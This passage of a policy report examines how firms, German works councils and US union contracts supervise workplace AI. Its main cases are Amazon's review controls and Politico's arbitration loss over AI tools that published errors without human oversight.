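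The accounts of the sign-off rule contradict each other. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, may have announced a rule that Amazon never put into force, or the newspaper may have misread his email. Amazon did apparently tighten its controls. Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site, according to CNBC reporting that Roytburg cites. NDTV relays a Business Insider report of a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems. If those reviews applied whether or not AI was involved, Amazon could truthfully deny having a new rule for AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the senior reviews as fact and recommends them to other companies.

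Both sides in this dispute have interests that could bias their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to customers and wanted over 80% of its own developers to use AI every week. The employees who spoke to reporters may resent that target, or the 30,000 corporate job cuts between October and January. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect its AI tools, which is close to Elish's argument. But in March Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting one team's error have a "broader impact than it should have".

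Whether a firm labels an incident "user error" or "AI error" also affects which control it tightens. If an engineer's permissions caused the incident, the remedy is to restrict them, but if the AI's advice did, the remedy is to check that advice, which slows down everyone who uses the tool. If the incident database allows only one cause per incident, a firm that picks "user error" every time will report that AI has never caused an outage. Recording the tool, the person's action, the permissions and the review separately would reduce arguments about the cause.

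Senior sign-off would also have taken a lot of time. If ten junior engineers each make six AI-assisted changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 15 hours a day, nearly all the working time of two senior engineers. If the seniors also had to meet their own deadlines, many of the sign-offs would probably become formalities.

### When reviewers catch errors

More time helps only if the reviewer has the right information. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, could stop a dangerous treatment because he knew his patient was on dialysis. A senior engineer at Amazon could have read a change line by line and still approved it if she couldn't see that the advice behind it came from an outdated wiki.

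Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A better AI system may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

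Airports project images of fictional weapons into baggage X-rays to give screeners more to find. A firm can plant errors in AI output for the same reason, and also use them to measure its reviewers' attention. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%, but her rate for errors that nobody thought to plant could be much lower.

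Breast screening in Sweden provides strong evidence that concentrating review on risky cases can work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software scored each image for risk. With the software, one radiologist read most images, two read the riskiest, and the software marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal procedure. They did 44% fewer readings and raised hardly any more false alarms.

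The trial measured radiologists and software together, so it can't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected. The radiologists had advantages that few claims handlers have. They were specialists who could see the whole image, calling a woman back for more tests was an ordinary part of their job, and the tests showed whether they had been right.

An insurer can get some of this feedback from blind re-checks of a random sample of claims, done with the full file. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when the volume triples, the insurer needs more reviewers or fewer drafts.

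## How works councils shape AI use in Germany

A reviewer who gets too little time for each case can rarely make her employer hire more people. In most large German firms, she can take the problem to a works council, which the employees of a workplace elect to represent them. Some of the council's legal rights over new technology let it delay an AI system until the employer agrees to conditions.

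A works council deals with a single employer and is separate from the unions, although its members often belong to one. Unions negotiate wages, usually for a whole industry, and can call strikes. A works council may not do either. Its power comes from co-determination, the requirement in the Works Constitution Act that the employer get the council's agreement, or a ruling that replaces it, before acting on certain matters.

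Employees can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff, but they have to start the process themselves, and in most small firms nobody does. *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut, 2025) reports, from a representative annual survey of employers, that only 7% of private establishments with five or more employees had a works council in 2024, down from 12% in 1996. These establishments were mostly large, so they employed 37% of the workers. That share was also down, from 49% in 1996.

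Council coverage varies widely across the places where AI matters most. In finance and insurance, 75% of employees worked in an establishment with a council, compared with 39% in information and communication. A large insurer will probably have to negotiate with its council over claims software, while a start-up with eight employees almost certainly won't.

### When an employer wants a tool that can monitor staff

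Suppose a German insurer wants software that drafts claim decisions and logs what each handler does with the drafts. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists more than a dozen rights that such a project could trigger, but only some of them let the council stop the software.

| Legal basis | What the employer must do | Can the council stop the tool? |
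|---|---|---|
| Section 80(2) | Give the council the documents and information it needs, throughout the project | No, but a court can enforce the duty |
| Section 80(3) | Pay for an expert to help the council assess the AI | No, though the assessment may cause delay |
| Section 90 | Inform and consult the council during planning | No |
| Section 87(1) no. 6 | Get the council's consent before using a system that can monitor behavior or performance | Yes |
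| Section 95 | Get consent for guidelines on selecting people, for example for transfer or dismissal | Yes, for that use |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Inform the council and affected employees before using a high-risk system at work | No |

The most important provision, Section 87(1) no. 6, covers technical systems "intended" to monitor employees, but Germany's Federal Labor Court applies it to any system capable of doing so. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for heads of personnel, explains that a system which produces scores or performance signals therefore needs the works council's consent even if the employer never meant to monitor anyone. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Südwesttextil, 2025), a position paper by a textile employers' association, says that a theoretical possibility of monitoring is enough. Most business software records who did what and when,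 so the provision probably covers most AI tools that a firm installs.

The insurer would go through roughly these steps:

1. It tells the council what it is planning, what the software does and how the software will affect the handlers' work.
2. The council may call in an expert at the insurer's expense.
3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, a written contract that binds the employer and applies directly to every employee it covers.
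4. If they can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair breaks ties. The committee decides whether and on what conditions the insurer may use the software, and its decision replaces the council's consent.
5. If the insurer starts using the software before then, the council can ask a labor court for an injunction. A court may also find that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system.

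Co-determination gives a works council what Brenscheidt calls a veto, but only until the committee rules. A council can't count on keeping out a tool that a neutral chair thinks is reasonable, but it can be fairly sure of delaying it.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act adds little where a council exists, because German law already requires the employer to inform the council, and earlier than the Act does. The article should make more difference in the 93% of private establishments without a council, where the employer will have to tell the affected employees directly. Employers who don't may face a fine. For uses such as ranking job applicants, the duty starts on 2 December 2027.

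Germany's law of 22 July implementing the Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect on 29 July. It made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, the main supervisor. The agency says it will oversee certain AI systems used to manage workers and take complaints about breaches of the Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A works council that learns too late about a high-risk system could presumably complain to the agency as well as go to a labor court.

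A committee text from the Bundestag, the German parliament, requires a first evaluation of this supervision within 18 months of the law taking effect, so by late January 2028. By then, employers will have had to comply with Article 26(7) for less than two months.

### Private ChatGPT accounts

The right to consent depends on how a firm provides an AI tool. A works council in Hamburg learned this after its employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology (Fingerle and Schubert 2024), allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work. Employees had to open private accounts and pay for them. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the company installed nothing on its own systems, but it put guidelines and a manual on its intranet and told employees to label results produced with AI.

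On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labor Court refused the group works council's request to make the company block ChatGPT and forbid its use. *Germany*, an analysis by Schulke and Papke for the law firm Littler, sets out the court's reasons. The company couldn't look into private accounts, so it couldn't use ChatGPT to monitor anyone. Browser records might show who had used ChatGPT, but the company and the council already had an agreement on browsers. The guidelines dealt only with how employees do their work, which the employer may decide alone, and the council hadn't shown a concrete risk to health.

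The company still had to inform and consult the council under section 90. But the court said that even a breach of this duty wouldn't justify an injunction.

Schulke and Papke expect a different result if a firm provides company accounts, because it could then see what employees do with them. The ruling therefore gives an employer that wants to avoid negotiating a reason not to provide company accounts, even though they would let its security staff see which data leave the firm. However, this is one decision by a lower court in an urgent procedure, and other courts may disagree.

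### How councils and managers deal with AI

The most detailed figures on works councils and AI come from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports telephone surveys of 385 firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025. All had a works council and at least 50 employees, and all were in manufacturing, energy or service industries with a lot of potential for AI. The share with at least one AI application in regular use rose from 50% to 62%.

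The researchers also interviewed council members at 224 of the firms in 2024 and 233 in 2025. The number reporting a special agreement on AI rose from four to 31, or from about 2% to 13%. The 2025 sample contained many new firms, but the number also rose from two to 12 among firms that took part in both years, so the increase seems to be real. Most councils still had no such agreement, though some may rely on older agreements about IT systems in general, which also became more common.

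Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two kinds of co-determination. About half of the councils reported a cooperative relationship in which managers regularly involved them. In 2025, 53% took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use and 35% in planning it. In the other half, where relations were marked by conflict, councils had to fight even for rights the law guarantees. These shares had hardly changed since 2024, despite the spread of AI.

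The low figure for planning is surprising because section 90 requires employers to consult the council at that stage. Either many employers ignore the duty, or many councils don't count a briefing as involvement. The low figure also matters for oversight, because planning is when someone decides what reviewers will see on their screens.

Many councils also lack the knowledge to use their rights. In 2025, 37% of council members at firms using AI said management had told them enough to understand the technology, up from 25%. A 2021 law strengthened councils' right to a funded expert for AI, but only 17% of councils had used their right to an expert, compared with 16% a year earlier. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a council that must consent to a system it doesn't understand has formal authority, while the employer or the software vendor keeps much of the real authority.

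Some works councils also argue with management about what counts as AI. In 2025, 28% of council members reported such a dispute, up from 22%. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think the cost of experts may be one reason. If a scheduling tool counts as AI, the council has a stronger claim to an expert at the firm's expense, which gives managers a reason to call the tool ordinary software and the council a reason to disagree.

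Council members didn't seem especially hostile to AI. They were less likely than managers to think it raised productivity (62% compared with 76%) and somewhat more likely to expect it to make individual performance more visible. But 40% said employees' acceptance of AI was high, compared with 25% of managers. Managers who blame the works council for a failed rollout may be misjudging how both the council and the staff view AI.

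### What a council can get for its consent

A council can win concessions on other matters by using its right to delay a tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer's claims software would save €150,000 a month. If the council refuses consent, the conciliation committee will take six months, cost the insurer €50,000, and then allow the software but limit what managers may do with its logs.

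If the council accepts the same limits today, the insurer gains

6 × €150,000 + €50,000 = €950,000.

The insurer should therefore be willing to promise not to lay off any claims handlers for two years if it expects this promise to cost less than €950,000. The council gains as well, because it uses its right over monitoring to get a job guarantee it had no right to demand. A committee ruling on monitoring wouldn't have included one.

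Real councils probably bargain this way too. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) note in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* that councils' legal powers are strong enough to make employers cooperate on matters those powers don't cover. Training is an easy concession for employers. Under the *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2025), a model agreement from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, the employer pays for AI training and holds it during working hours. The training must cover how the system works as well as how to operate it.

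Brenscheidt says councils usually care most about performance data. He advises employers to settle what the data are for, how long the firm keeps them, who can see them, and which conclusions about individuals are forbidden. Such promises are more credible in a works agreement than in an email from management, because a German council could take them to court. Amazon's employees had only the company's word that their AI use wouldn't count in performance reviews.

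The same clause can also weaken oversight. If the agreement forbids any evaluation of individuals, the insurer can't plant errors in the drafts to find out which handlers are reading them. The two sides could allow the test but report results only by team, or use them only to decide who needs training. The council might accept this, since handlers who have too little time per case could use the results to prove it.

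Brenscheidt's suggestions for human review would give managers different incentives. For performance ratings, he proposes that managers document their reasons for accepting an AI recommendation unchanged. Agreeing with the AI then takes more work than correcting it, whereas a claims handler who has to justify each rejection of an AI recommendation has the opposite incentive. For pay rises, he suggests a second review when the amount differs from the AI's figure by more than, say, 5%, which a busy manager can avoid by staying close to that figure.

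The employer's internal politics also affects the result. Brenscheidt warns that if the sales, IT and personnel departments each negotiate over their own tools, the council will ask every department for the best terms any of them has given. He recommends a single negotiating team. This should help the employer, but it could also slow down a department whose tool is harmless.

Works councils answer to the employees who elect them. Job applicants and insurance claimants have no vote, so a council has less reason to use its bargaining power to challenge an AI system that treats them unfairly. A council might also accept more detailed logs in return for a longer job guarantee.

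### Why firms with and without councils are hard to compare

Works councils may slow technology adoption, speed it up or change what firms buy. A simple comparison of firms with and without a council can't show which, because the two groups differ in other ways.

Differences in firm size alone can make works councils appear to double the use of AI, even if councils have no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 large firms and 900 small ones, 80 of the large firms and 45 of the small ones have a council. If 60% of large firms and 20% of small ones use AI, whether or not they have a council, then 57 of the 125 firms with a council use AI (46%), compared with 183 of the 875 firms without one (21%).

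Researchers can compare firms of similar size with and without councils, but other differences are harder to control for. Employees may elect a council because they expect layoffs, which would make councils look like the cause of a firm's problems. Good managers may both get on well with a council and choose good technology, which would make councils look more helpful than they are. All the firms in the Weizenbaum survey had councils, so the survey can't show what would have happened without one. It found that employees accept AI more readily where managers involve the council, but managers may find it easier to involve the council when a tool is already popular.

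### What happened when factories bought robots

The study by Findeisen and colleagues deals with selection bias better than most. They looked at German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and matched production workers there with workers at plants that had no robots. The workers in each pair had similar pay and experience, worked in the same industry, and were matched on whether their plant had a works council. The sample contained 17,721 workers at 718 plants.

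The researchers compared the effect of robots on workers' careers at plants with a council to the effect at plants without one. A permanent difference between the two kinds of plant, such as higher pay, therefore can't explain the result. The method fails if robots arrive alongside another change that differs between the two kinds of plant, for example if plants with councils tend to buy robots while expanding. The main result held when they accounted for plant size and for investment in buildings and computers.

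After the robots arrived, workers at plants with a council were about four percentage points more likely to keep their job than matched workers at plants without robots. Workers at plants without a council saw no such gain. For comparison, about 12% of all the workers had left their plant after three years. Councils made a difference mainly where replacement workers were easy to find, since employers kept their staff with or without a council when replacements were scarce.

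Works councils didn't raise wages on average, but they seem to have protected the pay of people doing routine manual work. These workers' wages fell at plants without a council and were about 3.5% higher at plants with one.

Employment grew about equally at plants with and without works councils, but those with councils hired fewer new people around the time the robots arrived. Councils therefore seem to have protected existing employees partly to the detriment of people who would otherwise have been hired. This is unsurprising, since only existing employees elect the councils.

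The plants with councils were no less likely than those without to adopt robots, and had about as many per worker. But their share of robots that work behind a safety fence, which tend to be larger and more productive, was 17 percentage points higher. They also trained a larger share of their workers. The gap was about five percentage points before the robots arrived, about 15 while they were being introduced, and seven afterward.

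Plants with councils also had higher value added per worker, by about 12% before adopting robots and 30% afterwards. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils make it costly to displace workers, so only robots with large benefits are worth buying. That might also lead fewer plants with councils to buy robots at all, but the researchers found no sign of this. They call their plant comparisons descriptive, and most rest on fewer than 270 plants. The 12% estimate is so imprecise that part of the rise to 30% could be due to chance.

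An earlier study is less favorable to councils. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) used the 2016 wave of the same employer survey and found less digital technology in establishments with a council, although councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. Councils may support machines that make their voters' work easier and resist others. The study compared different establishments at one point in time, so it is more exposed to selection bias than the robot study.

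Another way to reduce the problem is to study changes within councils. *Mitbestimmung wirkt* (Budde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2025) looked at establishments where the share of blue-collar workers on the council rose sharply after an election or a retirement. Job security then improved, while wages stayed stable. A retirement has little to do with the firm's technology or management, so this is fairly good evidence that councils themselves affect job security, though the study didn't look at AI.

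Robots may be a poor guide to AI. A welding robot replaces physical work and reveals little about the person next to it, whereas claims software records every decision a handler makes. Councils have more legal power over the claims software and probably more reason to use that power. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* will combine company records with new surveys to study how German councils affect the kind of AI that firms adopt. It runs until September 2028 and has not reported results yet.

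### The dispute over delay

Employers complain mainly that co-determination takes too long. AI vendors update their software often, and if each update can reopen negotiations, a tool may be out of date before employees are allowed to use it. Brenscheidt recommends that agreements separate important changes, which need a new negotiation, from minor ones, which need only notice and a review period. But someone still has to decide which changes are minor, and a new version of a model can behave quite differently even if the interface looks the same.

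In September 2026 the employers asked for wider changes. Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports that they consider co-determination too slow and sometimes too far-reaching. According to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), they want to restrict and speed up councils' participation in certain cases, so firms can act more freely in crises and restructurings. dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports that the metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the proposals.

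Martin Krzywdzinski, who co-wrote the Weizenbaum survey, admits that consulting the council may occasionally slow a rollout. In heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, he argues that the time is well spent because employees then accept the system more readily. Neither side seems to have measured how many weeks co-determination adds to a typical AI project, or how many of those weeks go into finding real faults. Employers cause some of the delay themselves if they bring in the council only after choosing the software.

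The government has cautiously taken up the employers' complaint. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), the governing coalition's program of 2 July, says that firms should be able to introduce software and updates more simply and quickly, in line with works councils' rights. It asks employers and unions to propose how to do this, possibly by changing works constitution law, and to finish their talks by mid-October. *German Government Reform Package* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the program contained no concrete legislative proposal on the matter.

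A faster procedure could weaken councils without removing any of their rights. If the conciliation committee in the insurer's case took one month instead of six, early consent would be worth €200,000 to the insurer instead of €950,000, so a job guarantee that costs €500,000 would no longer be worth giving. The committee could still limit the use of logs, so handlers would keep their protection against monitoring but lose most of their leverage over jobs. Unions therefore have reason to oppose even a reform that only sets deadlines.

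Unions also want new rules, but different ones. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), published in February by the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), calls for clear new rules on co-determination over AI and says that firms often introduce it badly. In December the DGB and the main employers' association agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that they couldn't agree on the role of co-determination.

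## How union contracts restrict and supervise AI in the United States

Most American employees have no elected body like a German works council that can hold up a new AI system. If they have a say over AI at all, they usually get it through a union contract. A clause about AI becomes a control in roughly five steps:

1. The union wins the clause in contract negotiations, usually by conceding something else or threatening to strike.
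2. The employer gives the union notice before introducing a tool that the clause covers.
3. If the union thinks the employer has broken the clause, it files a grievance, a formal complaint that the two sides first try to settle themselves.
4. If they can't settle it, the union can take it to grievance arbitration, where a neutral arbitrator hears evidence and decides whether the employer broke the contract.
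5. The arbitrator orders a remedy or leaves the two sides to negotiate one.

Courts seldom overturn an arbitrator's award. Williams (2026) reports in *Washington Post ordered to reinstate Black opinion writer* that an arbitrator required the newspaper to reinstate a writer it had fired, with full back pay and lost benefits. The case did not involve AI, but an arbitrator could order the same for a worker fired in breach of an AI clause.

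Arbitrators can only apply the existing contract. According to Bloomberg Law's *Key principles and strategies*, some contracts let a union take any dispute through the grievance procedure and others allow only disputes about what the contract means, but a demand to change the contract isn't a grievance under either kind of contract. A union whose contract has no provision covering AI may have to wait years for the next negotiations.

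### How many workers have such a clause

Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, as Katie Malone notes in a newsletter on AI and union contracts. In the private sector the share is about 6%.

The best figures on what union contracts contain come from a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports that 38% of members said their contract had at least one provision on software that monitors workers or helps manage them, and 42% didn't know. If the members who answered were right, about 4% of American workers belong to a union with such a provision. Even if everyone who didn't know had one too, the share would be only 8%.

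Most of these provisions are modest. The most common, which 23% of members reported, requires employers to tell workers before introducing a monitoring tool. Only 12% said they had a right to correct the data. The survey didn't ask about AI that writes articles or drafts claim decisions, so it doesn't show how many contracts require human review of such output.

Enforcement is harder because 42% of members didn't know, and someone has to notice a breach before the union can file a grievance. A journalist can see AI-written text on her employer's home page, but a warehouse worker probably can't see that an algorithm has started to set her schedule.

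### Politico's two AI products

The clearest case of a union using a contract to stop an AI tool is at Politico, an American political news company. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News belong to the PEN Guild, a unit of the NewsGuild union, and ratified their first contract in 2024.

The main AI clause in Politico's union contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Another clause, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*, applies when Politico or its employees use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering". That use must follow Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

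In August 2024, Politico began posting AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention at the top of its home page without human editing. It used them again for the vice presidential debate in October. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars.

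In March 2025 Politico launched Report-Builder, which wrote policy reports of about 500 words for subscribers to its premium service without an editor seeing them. Staff tested the tool by asking what some invented groups were lobbying for. Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reports that the tool described the Basket Weavers Guild's concerns about data privacy and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers' support for a tax break on tips. An early version also called the overturning of Roe v. Wade "potential", although it had happened in 2022 and Politico had been the first to report that it was coming.

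| Date | What happened | Months since the first grievance |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The guild files its first grievance | 0 |
| March 2025 | Report-Builder goes live | 7 |
| July 2025 | An arbitrator hears the case | 11 |
| November 2025 | The arbitrator rules for the guild | 15 |
| May 2026 | Politico agrees to withdraw both tools | 21 |

NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the grievances over both products to August 2024. But Report-Builder wasn't available until March 2025, so the guild probably complained about it later.

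### Management's defense and the award

Politico's managers argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply to Report-Builder. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relays Nieman Lab's report of the hearing transcript, in which deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output. He admitted that he wouldn't publish some of its reports as articles. The company also told Tani that the tool was a beta test of subscribers' most requested feature, and company leaders had earlier compared it to a search engine for Politico's reporting.

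Part of this defense is reasonable, since the oversight clause is about newsgathering and a tool that summarizes articles Politico has already published arguably doesn't gather news. The argument about departments is weaker because the clause covers use by "Politico or its employees", which isn't limited to the newsroom. And if tools without editorial review were exempt, a company could escape any duty to review AI output by giving the tool to a department that doesn't do such reviews.

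The arbitrator ruled against Politico on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild, he found that Politico had given no notice or chance to bargain over either product, and had released both with errors and without human oversight. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes the award as calling some of Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

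Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief said they respected the decision and would follow through on it, and added that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). After months of talks over the remedy, the company agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries.

The NewsGuild calls the ruling an important precedent. Wang (2025), writing on a labor law blog, describes it as one of the first to consider whether unions can enforce AI protections in journalism. An arbitration award binds only the employer and union involved, though other arbitrators may find it persuasive.

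### Why this clause had an effect

Because the clause set a specific duty, an arbitrator can easily check whether Politico gave 60 days' notice, but would struggle to decide whether it had used AI "responsibly".

A specific clause can also be too narrow. In Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025), a union complained that the transport company Transdev had created a new supervisor position without notice. Their contract required ten days' notice of bulletins about new "policies or procedures". The arbitrator ruled for the company because a position was neither. An employer could make a similar argument about an AI feature added in an update to software it already uses.

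The guild also had the right to take Politico to arbitration under the journalists' contract. A subscriber who paid for a false report could cancel her subscription, but she had no such right. A journalist usually can't take a case to arbitration alone either, because the union decides which grievances go forward.

Finally, Politico couldn't change the rule by itself. The New York Times shows why this matters. Its editorial principles already forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. But its managers resisted putting human oversight into the union contract in April 2026 because they think a changing technology requires flexibility, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). If the duty stays in company policy, managers can relax it when it becomes inconvenient, and no arbitrator can hold them to it.

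The managers have a reasonable case for flexibility. Tyson Evans, the chief product and brand officer of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told the *Review* it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". A ban on a particular use could seem misguided by the third year of a contract. A duty to give notice and bargain should remain useful for longer, because it lets the two sides decide about each tool when it arrives.

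### What 21 months of delay does to a rule

The PEN Guild had to object after each tool was already in use, whereas a German works council can delay a monitoring tool before its launch. Report-Builder apparently stayed available for about 14 months, including almost six months after the award.

A slow procedure can make ignoring a notice clause profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unreviewed AI product earns a company $50,000 a month. If the company gives notice and bargains, it launches two months later with human editors and earns $30,000 a month. If it ignores the clause, it earns $50,000 a month for 14 months, or $700,000, and then has to withdraw the product.

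Following the clause pays better only if the company expects to sell the product for more than about 25 months, since 23⅓ months at $30,000 also comes to $700,000. A manager who expects the product to be obsolete in two years, or expects to have changed jobs by then, does better by ignoring the clause. No evidence shows that Politico's managers reasoned this way, and they argued that the clause didn't apply. But the example suggests a union should ask for a penalty for late notice or the right to pause a tool during arbitration. Back pay doesn't help, because an unedited AI summary may not cost any particular journalist a day's wages.

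### What other contracts require

Kresge reviewed over 500 union contracts for *Negotiating Tech* (2025), a UC Berkeley Labor Center inventory of technology provisions from more than 175 of them. She chose the provisions to show the range of what unions have won, so the inventory doesn't show how common each one is. Many predate generative AI and refer to technology in general.

*Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, by Kresge, Rader and colleagues, reproduces or summarizes dozens of these clauses. Together, these clauses and Politico's contract include an example of each of the six controls that make up AI oversight.

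| Control | What one contract requires | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A committee approves wearable devices, and jointly hired experts decide which measurements are valid | Professional basketball players |
| Usage rules | Clubs may not cite sensor data when they negotiate a player's contract | Professional football players |
| Human review | AI used in newsgathering must involve human oversight | Politico's journalists |
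| Monitoring | A union representative sits on the group that tests, deploys and evaluates a spacing tool | Air traffic controllers |
| Incident reporting | The employer promptly tells a union contact about any breach of personal data | Air traffic controllers |
| Power to stop a system | Teams must stop using a device that the committee reviews and doesn't approve | Professional basketball players |

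The basketball players' contract is unusually strict, since few firms make an AI vendor prove each score is accurate before managers can use it. Star players are also hard to replace and can afford experts. Many other unions get only a seat on a committee that makes recommendations.

Some contracts limit the blame placed on individual employees. One agreement with IATSE, the film and stage crew union, requires the company to cover an employee's legal costs from claims over AI output, provided the employee wasn't negligent and followed company policy. This should make it harder to blame the nearest employee for a system's failure. An air traffic controllers' agreement allows data from one system to be used only to find problems across the organization, not to identify individuals, so controllers have less reason to hide mistakes.

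Several of the strongest clauses are in contracts with federal agencies, and unions have recently found these clauses harder to enforce. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Workers Denied Arbitration as Trump Takes Aim at Unions* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency canceled its union contract in August 2025, following an executive order by President Trump. One arbitrator said agencies were trying to pause cases until courts ruled on the order. The Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that a duty to arbitrate can continue after a contract ends, but this probably helps most with grievances that unions filed before the cancellation.

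### Journalists, screenwriters and dockworkers

The NewsGuild represents about 27,000 journalists and wants people to have the final say over everything that news organizations publish. But journalists' contracts differ a lot. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the ABC News contract of early 2025 forbids laying off current employees because of generative AI, and requires advance notice and two meetings a year about the technology. Staff at the Philadelphia Inquirer approved a contract with AI rules in October 2026 (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*).

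A union contract can affect whether a reporter's name appears on an AI-assisted story without preventing the story's publication. The newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI tool to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these stories carry the reporter's name and a note that AI helped produce them. At the Sacramento Bee, whose contract has AI provisions, reporters withhold their names, but the paper still publishes the stories. At the Idaho Statesman, Columbia Journalism Review found reporters who worried that keeping their names off AI versions would make them fall behind in page views, which their managers track.

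Hollywood screenwriters bargained mainly over consent and credit. Their 2023 contract followed a strike of almost five months and ran until 1 May 2026. It let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio couldn't require it. Studios had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. AI-written text didn't count as a writer's work, so a studio couldn't have a chatbot produce a first draft and then pay and credit a person only for a rewrite. These rules protect writers' income and reputations, but they don't require anyone to check what an AI wrote. Breaches are also hard to spot, because a writer can't easily tell whether a producer's notes came from a chatbot.

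Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went furthest in restricting the technology itself. In February 2025 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a contract that runs until 2030. It bans fully automated equipment and lets ports add partly automated equipment only under conditions that protect jobs. The ban is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a crane has an operator. In June 2024 the union had called off contract talks after it found a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that let trucks through without its members' labor. But such a ban applies even when the automated machine is safer, so it does little to identify which machines are dangerous.

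### Politics inside the union

Jeremy Schwartz, an economist at Loyola University Maryland, told Malone that teachers may see AI as an easier way to plan lessons, while longshore workers tend to see new systems as a threat to their jobs. Members of a single union can be just as divided, and its leaders need a majority of them to approve the contract.

Suppose a union has 300 members. AI threatens the jobs of 100 of them, and a clause requiring human review would be worth $3,000 a year to each. The other 200 like using AI, and the clause would cost each of them $200 a year in lost time. Management offers everyone a $500 raise if the union drops the clause. The clause is worth $260,000 to the members as a group and the raise $150,000, but the members choose the raise by 200 votes to 100. If AI threatened 200 members instead of 100, the clause would win. Neither result depends on whether the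 review would catch any errors.

Unions' demands also suggest that errors aren't their main concern. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reports that unions in contract talks are prioritizing language against mass layoffs and overly broad surveillance. Hertel-Fernandez found that unions that had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have a provision on monitoring or automated management, with a similar gap for unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions. These are correlations, and members who attend the sessions may just know their contract better. But they would make sense if unions mostly win such clauses when they are willing to fight for them, or when the members who care can make themselves heard.

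A critic could conclude that unions are unreliable overseers because they may trade a useful control for a raise, or defend a useless one for the work it creates. The Politico remedy lends this view some support. The contract required notice, bargaining and human oversight, so the guild could have accepted Report-Builder if editors reviewed its reports. But both products were discontinued, although the company said subscribers had been thrilled with early results. Perhaps editing every report would have cost more than the product earned, or perhaps the guild preferred not to have such a product. The guild's chair welcomed the result as a win for everyone who thinks journalism "must remain in human hands".

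Enforcing a rule takes work, and people with nothing at stake rarely do it. Politico's journalists tested the tool, taped printouts of its mistakes to an office wall, and pursued the case for 21 months. Politico's product team fixed some of the errors, including the one about Roe v. Wade, long before the award. The journalists' motives mattered little at this stage, since anyone could check that the basket weavers in the tool's output didn't exist.

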